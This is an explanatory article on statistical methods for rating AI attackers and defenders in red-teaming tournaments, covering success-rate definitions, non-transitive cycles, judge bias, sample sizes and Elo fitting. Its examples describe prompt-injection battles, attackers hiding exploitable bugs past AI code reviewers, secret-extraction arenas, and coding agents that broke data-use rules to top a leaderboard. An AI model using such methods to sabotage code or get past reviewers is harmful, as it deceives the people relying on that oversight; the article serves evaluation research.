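# Rating AI attackers and defenders when results are non-transitive

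## Attackers, defenders and the table of results

In an attacker-defender tournament, AI systems that attack play repeated matches against AI systems that defend. The attacker may try to break into a server, talk a coding assistant into helping with a cyberattack, or slip a harmful change past a code reviewer, and the defender tries to prevent it. Organisers often summarise the results as a ranking, chess-style ratings, or a single number showing which side is ahead. These summaries work well when strong competitors consistently beat weak ones, but they can mislead when an attacker beats some defenders and loses to others, or when the results form a cycle.

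### Matches and success rates

An attacker is a system that pursues a stated goal against an opponent, and a defender is a system that tries to stop it. A match is a contest between one attacker and one defender, with a fixed limit on time or attempts. Attacker and defender are roles, so the same model can attack in one match and defend in the next.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) call a match a "battle" in *Adaptive Adversaries*. Their attacker is a language model that writes text for another language model, the defender, to read during an ordinary task. The attacker has up to 15 attempts, sees how the defender responded to each, and wins as soon as one succeeds. In one scenario the defender drafts replies to support tickets, and the attack succeeds if a forbidden referral code appears in a reply.

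The attack success rate is the share of matches in which the attacker reached its stated goal. If every match ends in either a successful attack or a successful defence, the defender's success rate is one minus the attack success rate. A results table lists these rates with attackers in rows and defenders in columns. Jain and colleagues used the same three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) as both attackers and defenders, and ran 105 battles for each of the nine cells. Averaged over the three attackers, the attack success rate was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini.

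An invented table with two attackers and two defenders is enough to show most of the difficulties:

| | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 90% | 30% |
| **A2** | 20% | 60% |

Attacker A1 succeeds in 90% of its matches against defender D1 but in only 30% against D2. Attacker A2 succeeds in 20% against D1 and 60% against D2.

### Separate-role and both-role tournaments

In a separate-role tournament, each entrant has one role, and attackers meet only defenders. In the 2025 Amazon Nova AI Challenge, for example, five university teams built attackers and five others built defenders, which were coding assistants (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*). Each attacker met each defender in 200 conversations of at most five prompts and five replies, which makes 25 pairings and 5,000 conversations per tournament. The attacker won a conversation if a code-analysis tool found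 a security flaw in the assistant's Python code, or if a majority of a panel of three human experts decided that the assistant had helped with a cyberattack. Amazon kept the one-role rule for the next edition of the challenge, on web applications.

A separate-role tournament can also take place without live play. *CyberDual* (2026), a study of AI attackers and AI code reviewers, proposes that organisers collect every attacker's valid attacks, freeze them, and have every reviewer judge all of them. This method, still untried, would fill the whole table with comparable cells, but attackers could not adapt to each reviewer.

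In a both-role tournament, every entrant attacks and defends against the others. CyberArena, designed by a group including researchers from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, follows attack-and-defence capture-the-flag, a security game in which each side guards secret strings, or flags, on its own server and tries to steal the other side's. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) that 12 entrants played 466 valid matches of three 20-minute rounds. A match score has three equal parts: the rounds in which the entrant captured an opposing flag, the rounds in which it kept its own, and how well its service kept working. Playing every pairing exhaustively would have taken too much computing, so the organisers chose the matches they expected to be most informative.

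A both-role match contains two contests, X's attack on Y and Y's attack on X, and an overall result merges them. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports merged results. Each team fielded one attacking and one defending agent, and a model called alias1 won on 20% of the machines against GPT-5, tied on 40% and lost on 40%. These figures don't show whether alias1 attacked badly or defended badly. To find out, an organiser should record the two contests separately and treat "X attacking" and "X defending" as two competitors. The results table then has the same form as one from a separate-role tournament, with the same names along both edges.

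### Cycles of three and cycles of four

Results are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A chain of wins like this one, which returns to its start, is called a cycle. When competitors play each other many times, "A beats B" usually means that A wins more than half of the matches.

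Both-role tournaments can produce three-way cycles like that of rock-paper-scissors, because any three entrants can all play one another. A separate-role tournament cannot. Among any three of its entrants at least two share a role, and those two never meet. A chain of wins has to alternate between attackers and defenders, so it can return to its start only after an even number of steps. Two steps would require A1 to beat D1 and D1 to hold off A1, which contradict each other. The shortest possible cycle therefore has four steps, and the invented table contains one:

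- A1 beats D1 (90%).
- D1 holds off A2 (A2 succeeds only 20% of the time).
- A2 beats D2 (60%).
- D2 holds off A1 (A1 succeeds only 30% of the time).

There is no need to search separately for longer cycles. Liu, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Acyclic Dicolourings of Oriented Graphs*, prove that if two groups have met in full and every pairing has a winner, any cycle between the groups implies a four-step cycle. Suppose a six-step cycle runs A1, D1, A2, D2, A3, D3 and back to A1, each beating the next. A1 and D2 have also met. If D2 won, then A1, D1, A2 and D2 form a four-step cycle. If A1 won, then A1, D2, A3 and D3 form one. The same argument shortens any longer cycle. Liu and colleagues also prove that in tournaments where everyone meets everyone, any cycle implies a three-way cycle.

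To check a separate-role tournament for cycles, the organiser writes 1 in each cell where the attacker wins more than half of the matches and 0 in the others, then looks at every two-by-two block formed by a pair of rows and a pair of columns. *Oriented Bipartite Graphs and the Goldbach Graph* (2016) explains, in graph-theory terms, that a cycle exists exactly when one of these blocks has 1s on one diagonal and 0s on the other. A table of five attackers and five defenders has only 100 blocks to check, and a both-role tournament with 12 entrants has only 220 trios.

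A table that passes the check may still lack a single order of strength. None of the three preliminary tournaments of the Nova challenge contains a four-step cycle at the 50% mark. Yet in the first tournament, the third-placed attacker had the highest success rate of the five against the bottom-ranked defender (79%) and the lowest against the top-ranked one (1.5%). Cycles also disappear when the attackers' task is hard. If every figure in the invented table were a tenth as large, both defenders would beat both attackers most of the time and there would be no cycle, but A1 would still be better against D1 and A2 better against D2. For someone choosing an attacker to test a particular defender, that reversal matters more than whether each success rate is above or below 50%.

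### What an Elo rating predicts

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each competitor one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the chance of winning. Let R_A be the attacker's rating and R_D the defender's. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the formula in a form equivalent to this one:

chance that A beats D = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_D − R_A)/400))

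The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Equal ratings mean odds of 1 to 1, and each 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten, so a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 (a 91% chance of winning) and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. A 200-point lead multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, giving about 3.2 to 1. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), which describes a tournament for teams of game-playing agents, equates a 200-point lead with winning about 76% of the games that are not drawn.

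The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 90% chance 2.20 and a 10% chance −2.20. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so under Elo the log-odds of a match are the rating difference times a constant, about 0.00576 per point. The scale also stretches the extremes. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.50, because the second change cuts the number of losses to an eleventh.

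Because only rating differences matter, attackers and defenders can share one scale. Balduzzi and colleagues do something similar with AI agents and the tasks used to test them, treating both as players. Two attackers who never meet still have a rating difference, which depends entirely on how each did against the defenders.

The invented table shows where this breaks down. A1's 90% against D1 corresponds to a lead of 382 points, and its 30% against D2 to a deficit of 147. A1's results therefore put D2 529 points above D1. A2 trails D1 by 241 points and leads D2 by 70, so its results put D2 311 points below D1. No set of four ratings can fit both rows. A program that fits ratings to the table will still return four numbers, but they will mispredict the matches. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that all three moves receive the same rating, so Elo predicts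 an even contest even when the winner is certain.

### The strongest competitor and the leading side

People use tournament results to judge which competitor is strongest and whether attackers as a group are ahead of defenders. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one may not help answer the other.

The organisers of the Nova challenge ranked attackers by their average success rate across defenders, adjusted for how varied the successful attacks were. They ranked defenders by their average success rate across attackers, with a penalty for becoming less useful to ordinary users. Sahai and colleagues state that attackers and defenders "are not ranked against each other". CyberArena's leaderboard, with GPT-5.6 Sol first on 78.6 points and Claude Opus 5 second on 73.8, also does not show which side is ahead. Every entrant plays both roles, so the order could stay the same if attacking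 became easier for all of them equally. Comparing the two sides requires the separate attack results. 机器之心 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 could each solve the same 30 challenges when nobody was defending. Against live opponents, by the third round, they captured the flags in 52%, 37% and 35% of cases.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, asked only whether attackers or defenders are ahead. They ran 23 both-role matches with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, in every role, so the results could not rank competitors. Attacking agents gained a foothold on the opposing machine in 28.3% of 46 attempts, while defending agents repaired at least one weakness in 54.3%, a significant lead for defence. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when success also required keeping the service fully available, and to 15.2% when it further required that no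 intruder could have got in. Neither of these lower rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, but with 46 attempts on each side, a sizeable difference could easily go undetected. Under the definition of attack success rate given above, defenders would be well ahead in the same matches, since 71.7% of the attacks failed to gain a foothold.

Net advantage is a single figure for how far attackers as a group are ahead of or behind defenders. The simplest version is the average attack success rate across the results table, minus 50%. Another is the average Elo rating of the attackers minus that of the defenders. A third is the equilibrium value, the attack success rate when each side mixes its strategies so that neither can gain by changing its mix. The 50% mark is a convention, because a harder goal for the attackers lowers every success rate in the table even if the systems stay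 the same.

The four cells in the invented table average 50%, so the net advantage is zero, but an operator who runs D1 against A1 still loses nine matches in ten. The average also depends on which attackers and defenders entered. Over all 25 pairings of the first Nova tournament, before the adjustment for variety, attackers succeeded 31% of the time, 19 points below 50%. Against only the third- and fifth-ranked defenders, the same five attackers averaged 54%, which would have put them ahead.

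## Filling in the table: what counts as a win and how many matches it takes

An organiser can change the success rates in a results table without changing either competitor. A looser definition of success adds wins, and leaving out failed attempts reduces the number of matches counted. Chance also changes the rates, by more than most people expect.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The most reliable criteria are those a program can check. In *CyberDual*, the attacker hides a bug in a change to an open-source project and writes a short program, the exploit, that triggers it. An AI reviewer then examines the change and may edit it. The attacker wins if the exploit crashes the code both before and after review but does not crash a clean version. The reviewer's written verdict doesn't count, so a reviewer that rejects the change but leaves the bug in place still loses.

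Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe an arena in which an attacker writes prompts for a chatbot and a defender filters its inputs, its outputs, or both. The chatbot holds invented secrets, such as account numbers, so leaks can be checked against a list instead of being accepted because they look plausible. The criterion for a win also has to match the attacker's stated goal. An early version of the scoring had no clear category for rounds in which the chatbot leaked something the attacker had not asked for, and the scores in one thirty-round battle added up to 27. Shen and colleagues now grade such rounds as partial and leave them out of the attack success rate.

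When no program can determine the result, organisers often use a language model as the judge, and it may make different errors for different defenders. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems that attackers truly beat half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. For one system, the judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly credits 16% of failures, so the recorded success rate is 46%. For the other, it recognises 90% and wrongly credits 30%, so the recorded rate is 60%. Playing more matches would not remove this gap. People would have to re-mark a sample of each defender's matches to detect it.

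The definition of a win should also include the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one attack method got a single output per request while the other could pick the best of 392. An attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time. In a 15-attempt battle like those of Jain and colleagues, an attack with a 5% chance per independent attempt would succeed at least once 54% of the time.

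CAGE Challenge 4 is a benchmark in which a team of AI defenders protects a simulated company network from a scripted attacker and loses points for disruption. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that the simulator also deducts a point whenever a defender orders a machine to be restored, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the documentation. This penalty accounts for 40.3 of the 50.9 points between the two defenders that researchers use as reference points.

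### Choosing the denominator

*CyberDual* scores attackers and reviewers with different denominators. A reviewer's catch rate is the number of attacks caught divided by the number of valid attacks, because only a working attack tests a reviewer. The attack success rate is the number of valid attacks the reviewer missed divided by all the attacker's opportunities, or slots, because an attacker that produces nothing usable has failed. Of 1,470 slots, 103 ended with nothing to grade, 279 held an invalid attack and 1,088 held a valid one. *CyberDual* also fully tested the frozen-attack method described earlier by giving three reviewers the same 1,088 attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 14.3% of these valid attacks, which gives an attack success rate of 10.6% over all slots.

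| How the match ended | In the reviewer's catch rate | In the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker refused or submitted nothing gradeable | Left out | Attacker's loss |
| Attack was invalid | Left out | Attacker's loss |
| Reviewer's edit stopped the exploit | Catch | Attacker's loss |
| Reviewer broke the build, tampered with crash reports or reverted the whole change | Not a catch | Attacker's loss |
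| Exploit still worked after review | Not a catch | Attacker's win |
| Reviewer refused three times, or the review failed to run | Left out | Left out |

The choice of denominator can change the order of the attackers. On tasks where the attacker could see the project's real fix, Sonnet 5 got 7 of its 32 valid attacks past the reviewer, Claude Opus 4.8 (22%), and Kimi K3 got 8 of 45 past it (18%). As a share of the 70 slots each attacker had, Kimi K3 leads by 11.4% to 10%. The rate per slot is usually more relevant to a threat, because it also counts the times someone asked the model for an attack and it didn't produce a valid one.

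Retries complicate the counting of refusals. *CyberDual* repeats a refused request with the same prompt and counts the slot as refused only if every attempt fails. When Opus 4.8 played the attacker with only a written task description, it refused 276 of 327 attempts (84%), but 20 of its 70 slots (29%) counted as refused. An organiser who reports either figure should therefore say how many retries were allowed.

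Organisers should set the rules for excluding matches before anyone sees the results. In *CyberDual*, the first gradeable submission fills a slot whether or not it works, so attackers cannot discard their failures. The rules should also cover cheating. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had AI coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores, so deciding how to treat those runs afterwards would in effect mean choosing the winner.

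### When a third party decides the result

In some tournaments, a system that belongs to neither side can settle the match. In ACEA, an attack may pass the defender's filter and still fail because the chatbot declines to answer. Shen and colleagues ran one attacker against four defences. Two used a three-stage filter and two used a minimal one that asks a model a single yes-or-no question, with either a large or a small model behind each. These are the attack success rates over thirty rounds on two of the target chatbots:

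| Defence | Target 2 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-stage filter, large model | 3% | 0% |
| Three-stage filter, small model | 0% | 0% |
| Minimal filter, large model | 0% | 63% |
| Minimal filter, small model | 0% | 70% |

On Target 2 the four defences look equally good. On Target 4 the minimal filters fail about two times in three, while the three-stage filters stop every attack. The attack success rate against the weakest defence rises from 0% on Target 2 to 70% on Target 4, although neither the attacker nor the defence has changed. Based on request logs, Target 2 appears to have run on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Target 4 on Ministral 3B, a much smaller model.

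A defender can also get credit for the chatbot's refusals. Shen and colleagues define the defence rate as the share of rounds in which the attacker obtained nothing. In one thirty-round run, a minimal defence blocked nothing, but the defence rate was 100% because the chatbot refused every attack. The arena therefore records how each round ended: the defence blocked the prompt, the defence altered the reply, the chatbot refused by itself, or the attack succeeded. The attributed defence rate is the share of rounds that ended in one of the first two ways, and in this run it was 0%. Another defence blocked all six attacks it faced and scored 100% on both measures.

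The attributed rate can still overstate the value of a defence that blocks attacks the chatbot would have refused anyway. ACEA generates and scores the chatbot's reply to a blocked prompt without delivering it, so an organiser could use those scores to count only the blocked attacks that would otherwise have worked.

The organiser can compare filters by using the same target chatbot in every cell of the results table, or compare complete products by treating each combination of filter and chatbot as one defender. Comparing filters requires a target that attackers sometimes beat, because one that refuses everything fills the table with zeros.

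### How much identical runs differ

Language models generate text partly at random, and small differences can grow over a long task. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of programming problems. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted, and still varied when the models' randomness setting was zero.

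Shen and colleagues ran the weakest defence against another chatbot three times, with thirty rounds in each run, and the attack success rates were 20%, 0% and 20%. The average is 13%. If each round had an independent 13% chance of success, a run would have no successes only about 1.4% of the time. The rounds were probably not independent, because the arena passes hints from one round to the next, so an early success or failure can affect the rest of the run. Thirty linked rounds therefore give less information than thirty separate matches, and the safest way to measure the noise is to repeat whole runs.

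Repeating the same scenarios does not remove the problem. The official evaluation for CAGE Challenge 4 fixes the seeds that determine the simulator's random events, but it does not fix the defender's own random choices. When Rice and colleagues ran one defender several times on the same 100 seeds, its average score differed by as much as 14.9 points between runs, about three times the 4.65-point gap between first and second place on the benchmark's leaderboard. In one comparison, one run did better than the other in 66 of the 100 episodes, enough to be statistically significant on a standard test even though the defender was the same.

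Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated how such noise affects rankings. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Comparisons based on three runs of each put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Resolving the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

### How many matches a cell needs

If matches are independent, the uncertainty in a success rate depends on the rate p and the number of matches n. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate 95% of the time, and the simplest version is

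p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 matches and a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.05 and the 95% confidence interval is 50% plus or minus 9.8 points. The margin is about 18 points with 30 matches, about 7 with the 200 conversations per pairing in the Nova challenge, and about 5 with 400 matches. Halving the margin takes four times as many matches.

Comparing two cells takes more matches than estimating one, because both are uncertain. With 100 matches in each and win rates near 50%, the difference between them is uncertain by about 14 points either way. An organiser needs about 385 matches per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 50% and 60%, or more than 9,600 for a table of five attackers and five defenders. An attacker's average over five defenders needs fewer matches per cell, and at 100 it is accurate to within about 4.4 points. A tournament can therefore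 be large enough to rank attackers but too small to show which attacker is best against which defender. CyberArena's 466 matches come to about seven for each of its 66 possible pairings, too few to judge most pairings individually.

The simple formula breaks down when successes are rare. After 0 successes in 30 matches it gives 0% plus or minus nothing, as if the defender were certain never to lose. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that intervals of this kind miss the true rate too often in small samples, and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval, with z = 1.96, is

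(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

It gives 0% to 11% for 0 successes in 30. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses it for win-or-lose results after tests on simulated and real data. For the weakest ACEA defence, it gives 0% to 11% on Target 2 and 52% to 83% on Target 4. The difference between targets is far too large to be this kind of noise, but the 63% and 70% on Target 4 are indistinguishable.

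### Cycles produced by chance

If three equally strong competitors each play the others once, there are eight equally likely sets of results, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction. Chance alone therefore produces a cycle one time in four. A both-role tournament with 12 equal entrants has 220 trios, so chance would produce about 55 cycles.

Cycles are less common when players differ in strength, but they still occur. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) considers a tournament in which the better player wins each match with the same probability p. Its result implies that a trio forms a cycle with probability p(1 − p). If the better player wins 75% of the time, that is 19%, or about 41 of the 220 trios, even though the players have a clear order of strength.

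In a two-by-two table of attackers and defenders, the four matches have 16 possible sets of results. Moon and Moser (1962) note in *On the Distribution of 4-Cycles in Random Bipartite Tournaments* that two of these are cycles, so random results form a cycle one time in eight. A five-by-five table contains 100 two-by-two blocks and would therefore have 12.5 cycles on average by chance. Their formula gives a standard deviation of about 5.4, so anything from 2 to 23 cycles would be unremarkable. The expected number falls when attacks rarely succeed. If every attack has the same chance q of succeeding, a block forms a cycle with probability 2q²(1 − q)², which is 12.5% when q is one half but only 1.6% when q is one tenth.

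If the competitors are truly equal, playing more matches does not make these cycles rarer, because chance still decides which of them finishes above 50%. The extra matches do show that every rate is close to 50%.

### Signs that a cycle is only noise

Establishing a cycle requires establishing every link in it, and the weakest link in the invented table is A2's 60% success rate against D2. After 30 matches, the Wilson interval for that cell runs from 42% to 75%, so D2 may well be the stronger, in which case there is no cycle. After 100 matches, it runs from 50.2% to 69%, just above 50%. The reversal in the same table is easier to establish. Thirty matches per cell are enough, because it requires only that A1 do better than A2 against D1 (90% to 20%) and worse against D2 (30% to 60%).

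Chance cycles also tend to change when the tournament is run again. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that rank people for housing and emergency care, treats cycles within a run and disagreement between runs as separate problems. A process can produce the same cycle every time, or a ranking that has no cycles but changes with each run. Counting the cycles in one run is not enough to distinguish lasting cycles from chance ones. In a large tournament where a third of the players are rock, a third paper and a third scissors, with coin tosses deciding matches inside each group, a quarter of all trios form cycles, the same share as if every match were a coin toss. A second run can distinguish these two tournaments, because among equal competitors a particular three-way cycle returns in the same direction only one time in eight, and a particular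 four-step cycle one time in 16.

An organiser who searches the whole table for cycles will probably find some that look convincing by chance. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) gives a significance test for a single cycle, but at the usual 5% threshold such a test would flag about five of 100 blocks in a table with no real cycles. It is safer to find a suspicious cycle in one set of matches and test it on new matches.

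Repeating the matches won't remove a false cycle if the judge misreads one defender's style of answer or if one cell used a more compliant chatbot than the others. The same cycle will return each time with a narrower interval. In the first case, it should disappear when people re-mark the matches, and in the second, when every cell uses the same chatbot.

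## Fitting Elo ratings to attackers and defenders

Once the results table is full, the organiser can give each competitor one rating per role by choosing the ratings that best predict the recorded success rates. These ratings depend on details that a leaderboard rarely shows, such as which pairings the organiser scheduled and how many near-copies of one system entered.

### One rating for each role

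Elo's system suits games like chess, in which both players have much the same task. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, describe it as a method for symmetric games. Attacking and defending are different tasks, so the model for a results table gives each role its own ratings. If a_i is the rating of attacker i and d_j the rating of defender j, then

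log-odds that attacker i beats defender j = a_i − d_j

This is the Elo formula in natural units, and multiplying a rating by about 174 converts it to Elo points. *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021) proposes a larger revision for games in which the two sides differ.

A system that plays both roles gets two ratings, which can differ widely. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 negotiations among 15 language-model agents for *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*. In each negotiation, a requester tried to get money from a holder who had $100 and was told to keep as much of it as possible. Agents' win rates as requester and as holder were barely correlated (0.14). Gemma-3-4B had the second-highest rating as a requester and the twelfth-highest as a holder, so a single rating would have been inaccurate for both roles.

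Educational testing has used the same equation since about 1960, calling it the Rasch model after the mathematician Georg Rasch. *Estimating parameters of a multipartite loglinear graph model via the EM algorithm* (2014) gives the original form, in which the log-odds that a person answers a test item correctly equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. Attackers correspond to persons and defenders to items. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) describes persons and items as two groups with links only between the groups, like the attackers and defenders in a separate-role tournament.

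*A Move in the Security Measurement Stalemate* (Pieters, van der Ven and Probst, 2012) brought the idea to computer security by rating attackers against the controls that protect a system. *Quantitative Penetration Testing with Item Response Theory (extended version)* (2013) applied it to penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The method estimates how hard each step of an attack is and can account for the testers' skill, though the evidence for it comes from simulations.

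The model strongly constrains how two attackers compare, even though they never play each other. Consider the occasions when each plays one match against the same defender and exactly one of them succeeds. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) repeats a 1978 argument by the psychometrician David Andrich, which shows that the defender's rating cancels out of the chance that the successful one is the first attacker. That chance must therefore be the same for every defender. In the invented table, however, when only one of A1 and A2 succeeds, it is A1 97% of the time against D1 but only 22% of the time against D2.

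### The gap between attackers and defenders

Adding the same number to every Elo rating changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. The ratings therefore need a fixed reference point. *The Token Games* (2026), a contest in which language models set each other puzzles, gives a rating of 1000 to the model whose name comes first in the alphabet. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the leaderboard of Game Arena, where 39 language models play ten games. When new models join, the organisers hold the average rating of 15 unchanged models fixed so that the newcomers do not shift the other models' ratings.

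Only one such choice can be made for the whole table. After that, the data determine the gap between the mean attacker rating and the mean defender rating, which is one of the measures of net advantage defined earlier. An organiser who sets both means to 1500 has made the choice twice, so the gap will be zero however lopsided the results were.

Sadab and colleagues rated both roles on one scale. Every rating started at 1500, but each match moved points between a requester and a holder, so the two averages drifted apart. The final ratings average 1374 for requesters and 1626 for holders, the defending side, a gap of 252 points. The gap depends on who took part. With the same ratings, it would have been about 80 points if only the four weakest holders had played, and 314 if only the 11 strongest had.

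Some both-role tournaments deliberately remove the gap. In Dark Hex, one of the Game Arena games, the player who moved first won 61.6% of 2,424 matches, equivalent to a lead of 82 Elo points. Plomecka and colleagues have each pair of models play in both orders, which cancels the first player's advantage and makes the ranking fairer. An organiser could balance attack and defence in the same way, but that would cancel the net advantage.

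### A maximum-likelihood fit of the invented table

Maximum likelihood picks the ratings under which the recorded results would have been most probable. For this model, that means each competitor's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. If every pairing in the invented table has the same number of matches, the fitted rates must add up to 120% across A1's row, 80% across A2's row, 110% down D1's column and 90% down D2's column. They must also fit the equation a_i − d_j. Only one set of rates does both:

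| Pairing | True attack success rate | Fitted rate | Predicted favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 against D1 | 90% | 65% | A1 (right) |
| A1 against D2 | 30% | 55% | A1 (wrong) |
| A2 against D1 | 20% | 45% | D1 (right) |
| A2 against D2 | 60% | 35% | D2 (wrong) |

On a scale centred on 1500, the ratings are 1571 for A1, 1536 for D2, 1464 for D1 and 1429 for A2. Attackers and defenders both average 1500, so the mean gap is zero. Every cell is off by 25 percentage points, and the fit predicts the wrong favourite in two of the four pairings, even though the ranking looks reasonable.

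More matches would not help. The fit uses only the row and column totals (its sufficient statistics), so any table with the same totals gets the same ratings. If A1's rates were 50% against D1 and 70% against D2, and A2's were 60% and 20%, the fit would produce exactly these four numbers, even though A1 would then be a strong choice against D2 instead of a weak one. Extra matches narrow the uncertainty around each rating, which can make a wrong prediction look more reliable.

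### Updating ratings after every match

Elo ratings in chess do not come from a single fit to all the results. They change after each match:

new R_A = old R_A + K × (S − P)

Here S is 1 if the attacker won and 0 if it lost, P is the attacker's chance of winning as predicted by the old ratings, and K is the step size. The defender's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. With K = 24, the value Sadab and colleagues used, an attacker gains 12 points for winning an even match. An attacker with a predicted 90% chance of winning gains 2.4 points for a win and drops 21.6 for a loss.

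Match-by-match updates and maximum-likelihood fitting have the same target. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that if a chain of matches connects all the competitors, exactly one set of ratings has an expected change of zero, and that set is the maximum-likelihood fit. This holds even when the results run in cycles. Match-by-match ratings keep moving around these values because every new result changes them.

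Match order matters because recent results count for more. Suppose an attacker and a defender both start at 1500 and K is 24. If the attacker wins ten matches and then loses ten, it finishes 89 points behind, with a predicted success rate of 38%. If the losses come first, it finishes 89 points ahead, with a predicted rate of 62%. A batch fit, which uses all the matches at once, rates them equally in both cases. Halving K to 12 shrinks the final gap to 30 points, but the ratings then respond more slowly, so ten straight wins give a lead of 103 points instead of 180.

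Both problems appear in the negotiation tournament. Sadab and colleagues report that their ratings depend slightly on the order in which games finished. Grok-4.1-Fast won every game as a holder but is rated 1707, one point below Gemini-2.5-Flash, which won 98.6%. The ratings also predict that an average requester facing all 15 holders would win about 21% of the time, but requesters won only 14% of the games and drew another 3%. A likely reason is that every rating began at 1500 and had too few games to move far enough from it. A batch fit would have matched the overall success rate by construction.

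Updating Elo ratings after each match makes sense for people, whose skill changes over the years. Plomecka and colleagues instead periodically refit the ratings to all results together, because a released model with fixed weights does not improve between matches. They treat a model as a new entrant when the software around it changes. The same approach suits most attacker-defender tournaments, except when an attacker learns from its earlier matches, since its old results may no longer describe it.

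### How the choice of pairings changes the ratings

Hamilton and colleagues also prove that the final ratings depend on how often each pair plays, unless the true log-odds are exactly additive, meaning that some set of ratings reproduces all of them. Playing more matches on the same schedule does not remove this dependence.

Their proof compares schedules in which only one chain of matches connects any two competitors. The invented table becomes such a schedule if the organiser leaves out one pairing. The ratings then reproduce the other three success rates perfectly and extrapolate to the missing one:

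| Pairing left out | Predicted rate for it | True rate | Mean attacker rating minus mean defender rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 against D1 | 7% | 90% | −194 |
| A1 against D2 | 98% | 30% | +226 |
| A2 against D1 | 97% | 20% | +226 |
| A2 against D2 | 1% | 60% | −194 |

The competitors and their true success rates are the same in every row, but the net advantage ranges from a clear lead for defence to a clear lead for attack. The order of the attackers changes too. A1 is 623 points above A2 when the organiser leaves out A2 against D2, but 218 points below A2 when the organiser leaves out A1 against D1. The organiser could not detect this from the data, because the ratings fit the matches that took place perfectly.

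This is a concern for tournaments that choose matches as they go, as CyberArena did. Game Arena's scheduler also concentrates on close contests. Pairs of models within 40 points of each other used 95.6% of their allowed matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%. When Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduler on a complete chess tournament of 18 models, it reproduced the full ranking almost exactly with 1,462 of the 6,120 games. That is good evidence for chess, the only game where they could make this comparison with real results. But chess is probably an easy case, since the best and worst models on its current leaderboard are 1,648 points apart. In a game with strong matchup effects, skipping a pairing because the ratings already seem certain could hide the result that contradicts them.

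The simplest protection is to play every attacker against every defender equally often. If the numbers of matches differ, the organiser can fit the success rates weighting each pairing equally, so that heavily played pairings don't dominate. Plomecka and colleagues similarly give each of the ten games the same total weight. Equal weighting makes the ratings independent of the schedule, as long as every pairing has enough matches, but it does not correct the 25-point errors in the invented table.

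### Competitors that never lose

If A beats B five times in a row, the probability of that result is p^5, where p is A's chance of winning each match. This probability is largest when p is 1, which requires an infinite rating difference in the Elo formula. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) gives this example and lists the situations in which the fit fails: a competitor never loses, a competitor never wins, one group always beats another, or two groups never meet.

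A single cell of 0% or 100% therefore doesn't always make a rating infinite. If A1 beat D1 every time in the invented table, all four ratings would still be finite, because A1 sometimes loses to D2 and D1 sometimes stops A2. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) explains that ratings are finite only if the network of results is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of individual match wins leads from every competitor to every other. No such chain can lead to a defender that stopped every attack, as the three-stage filters on Target 4 in the ACEA arena did, so its maximum-likelihood rating is infinite. Two such defenders cannot be ranked against each other.

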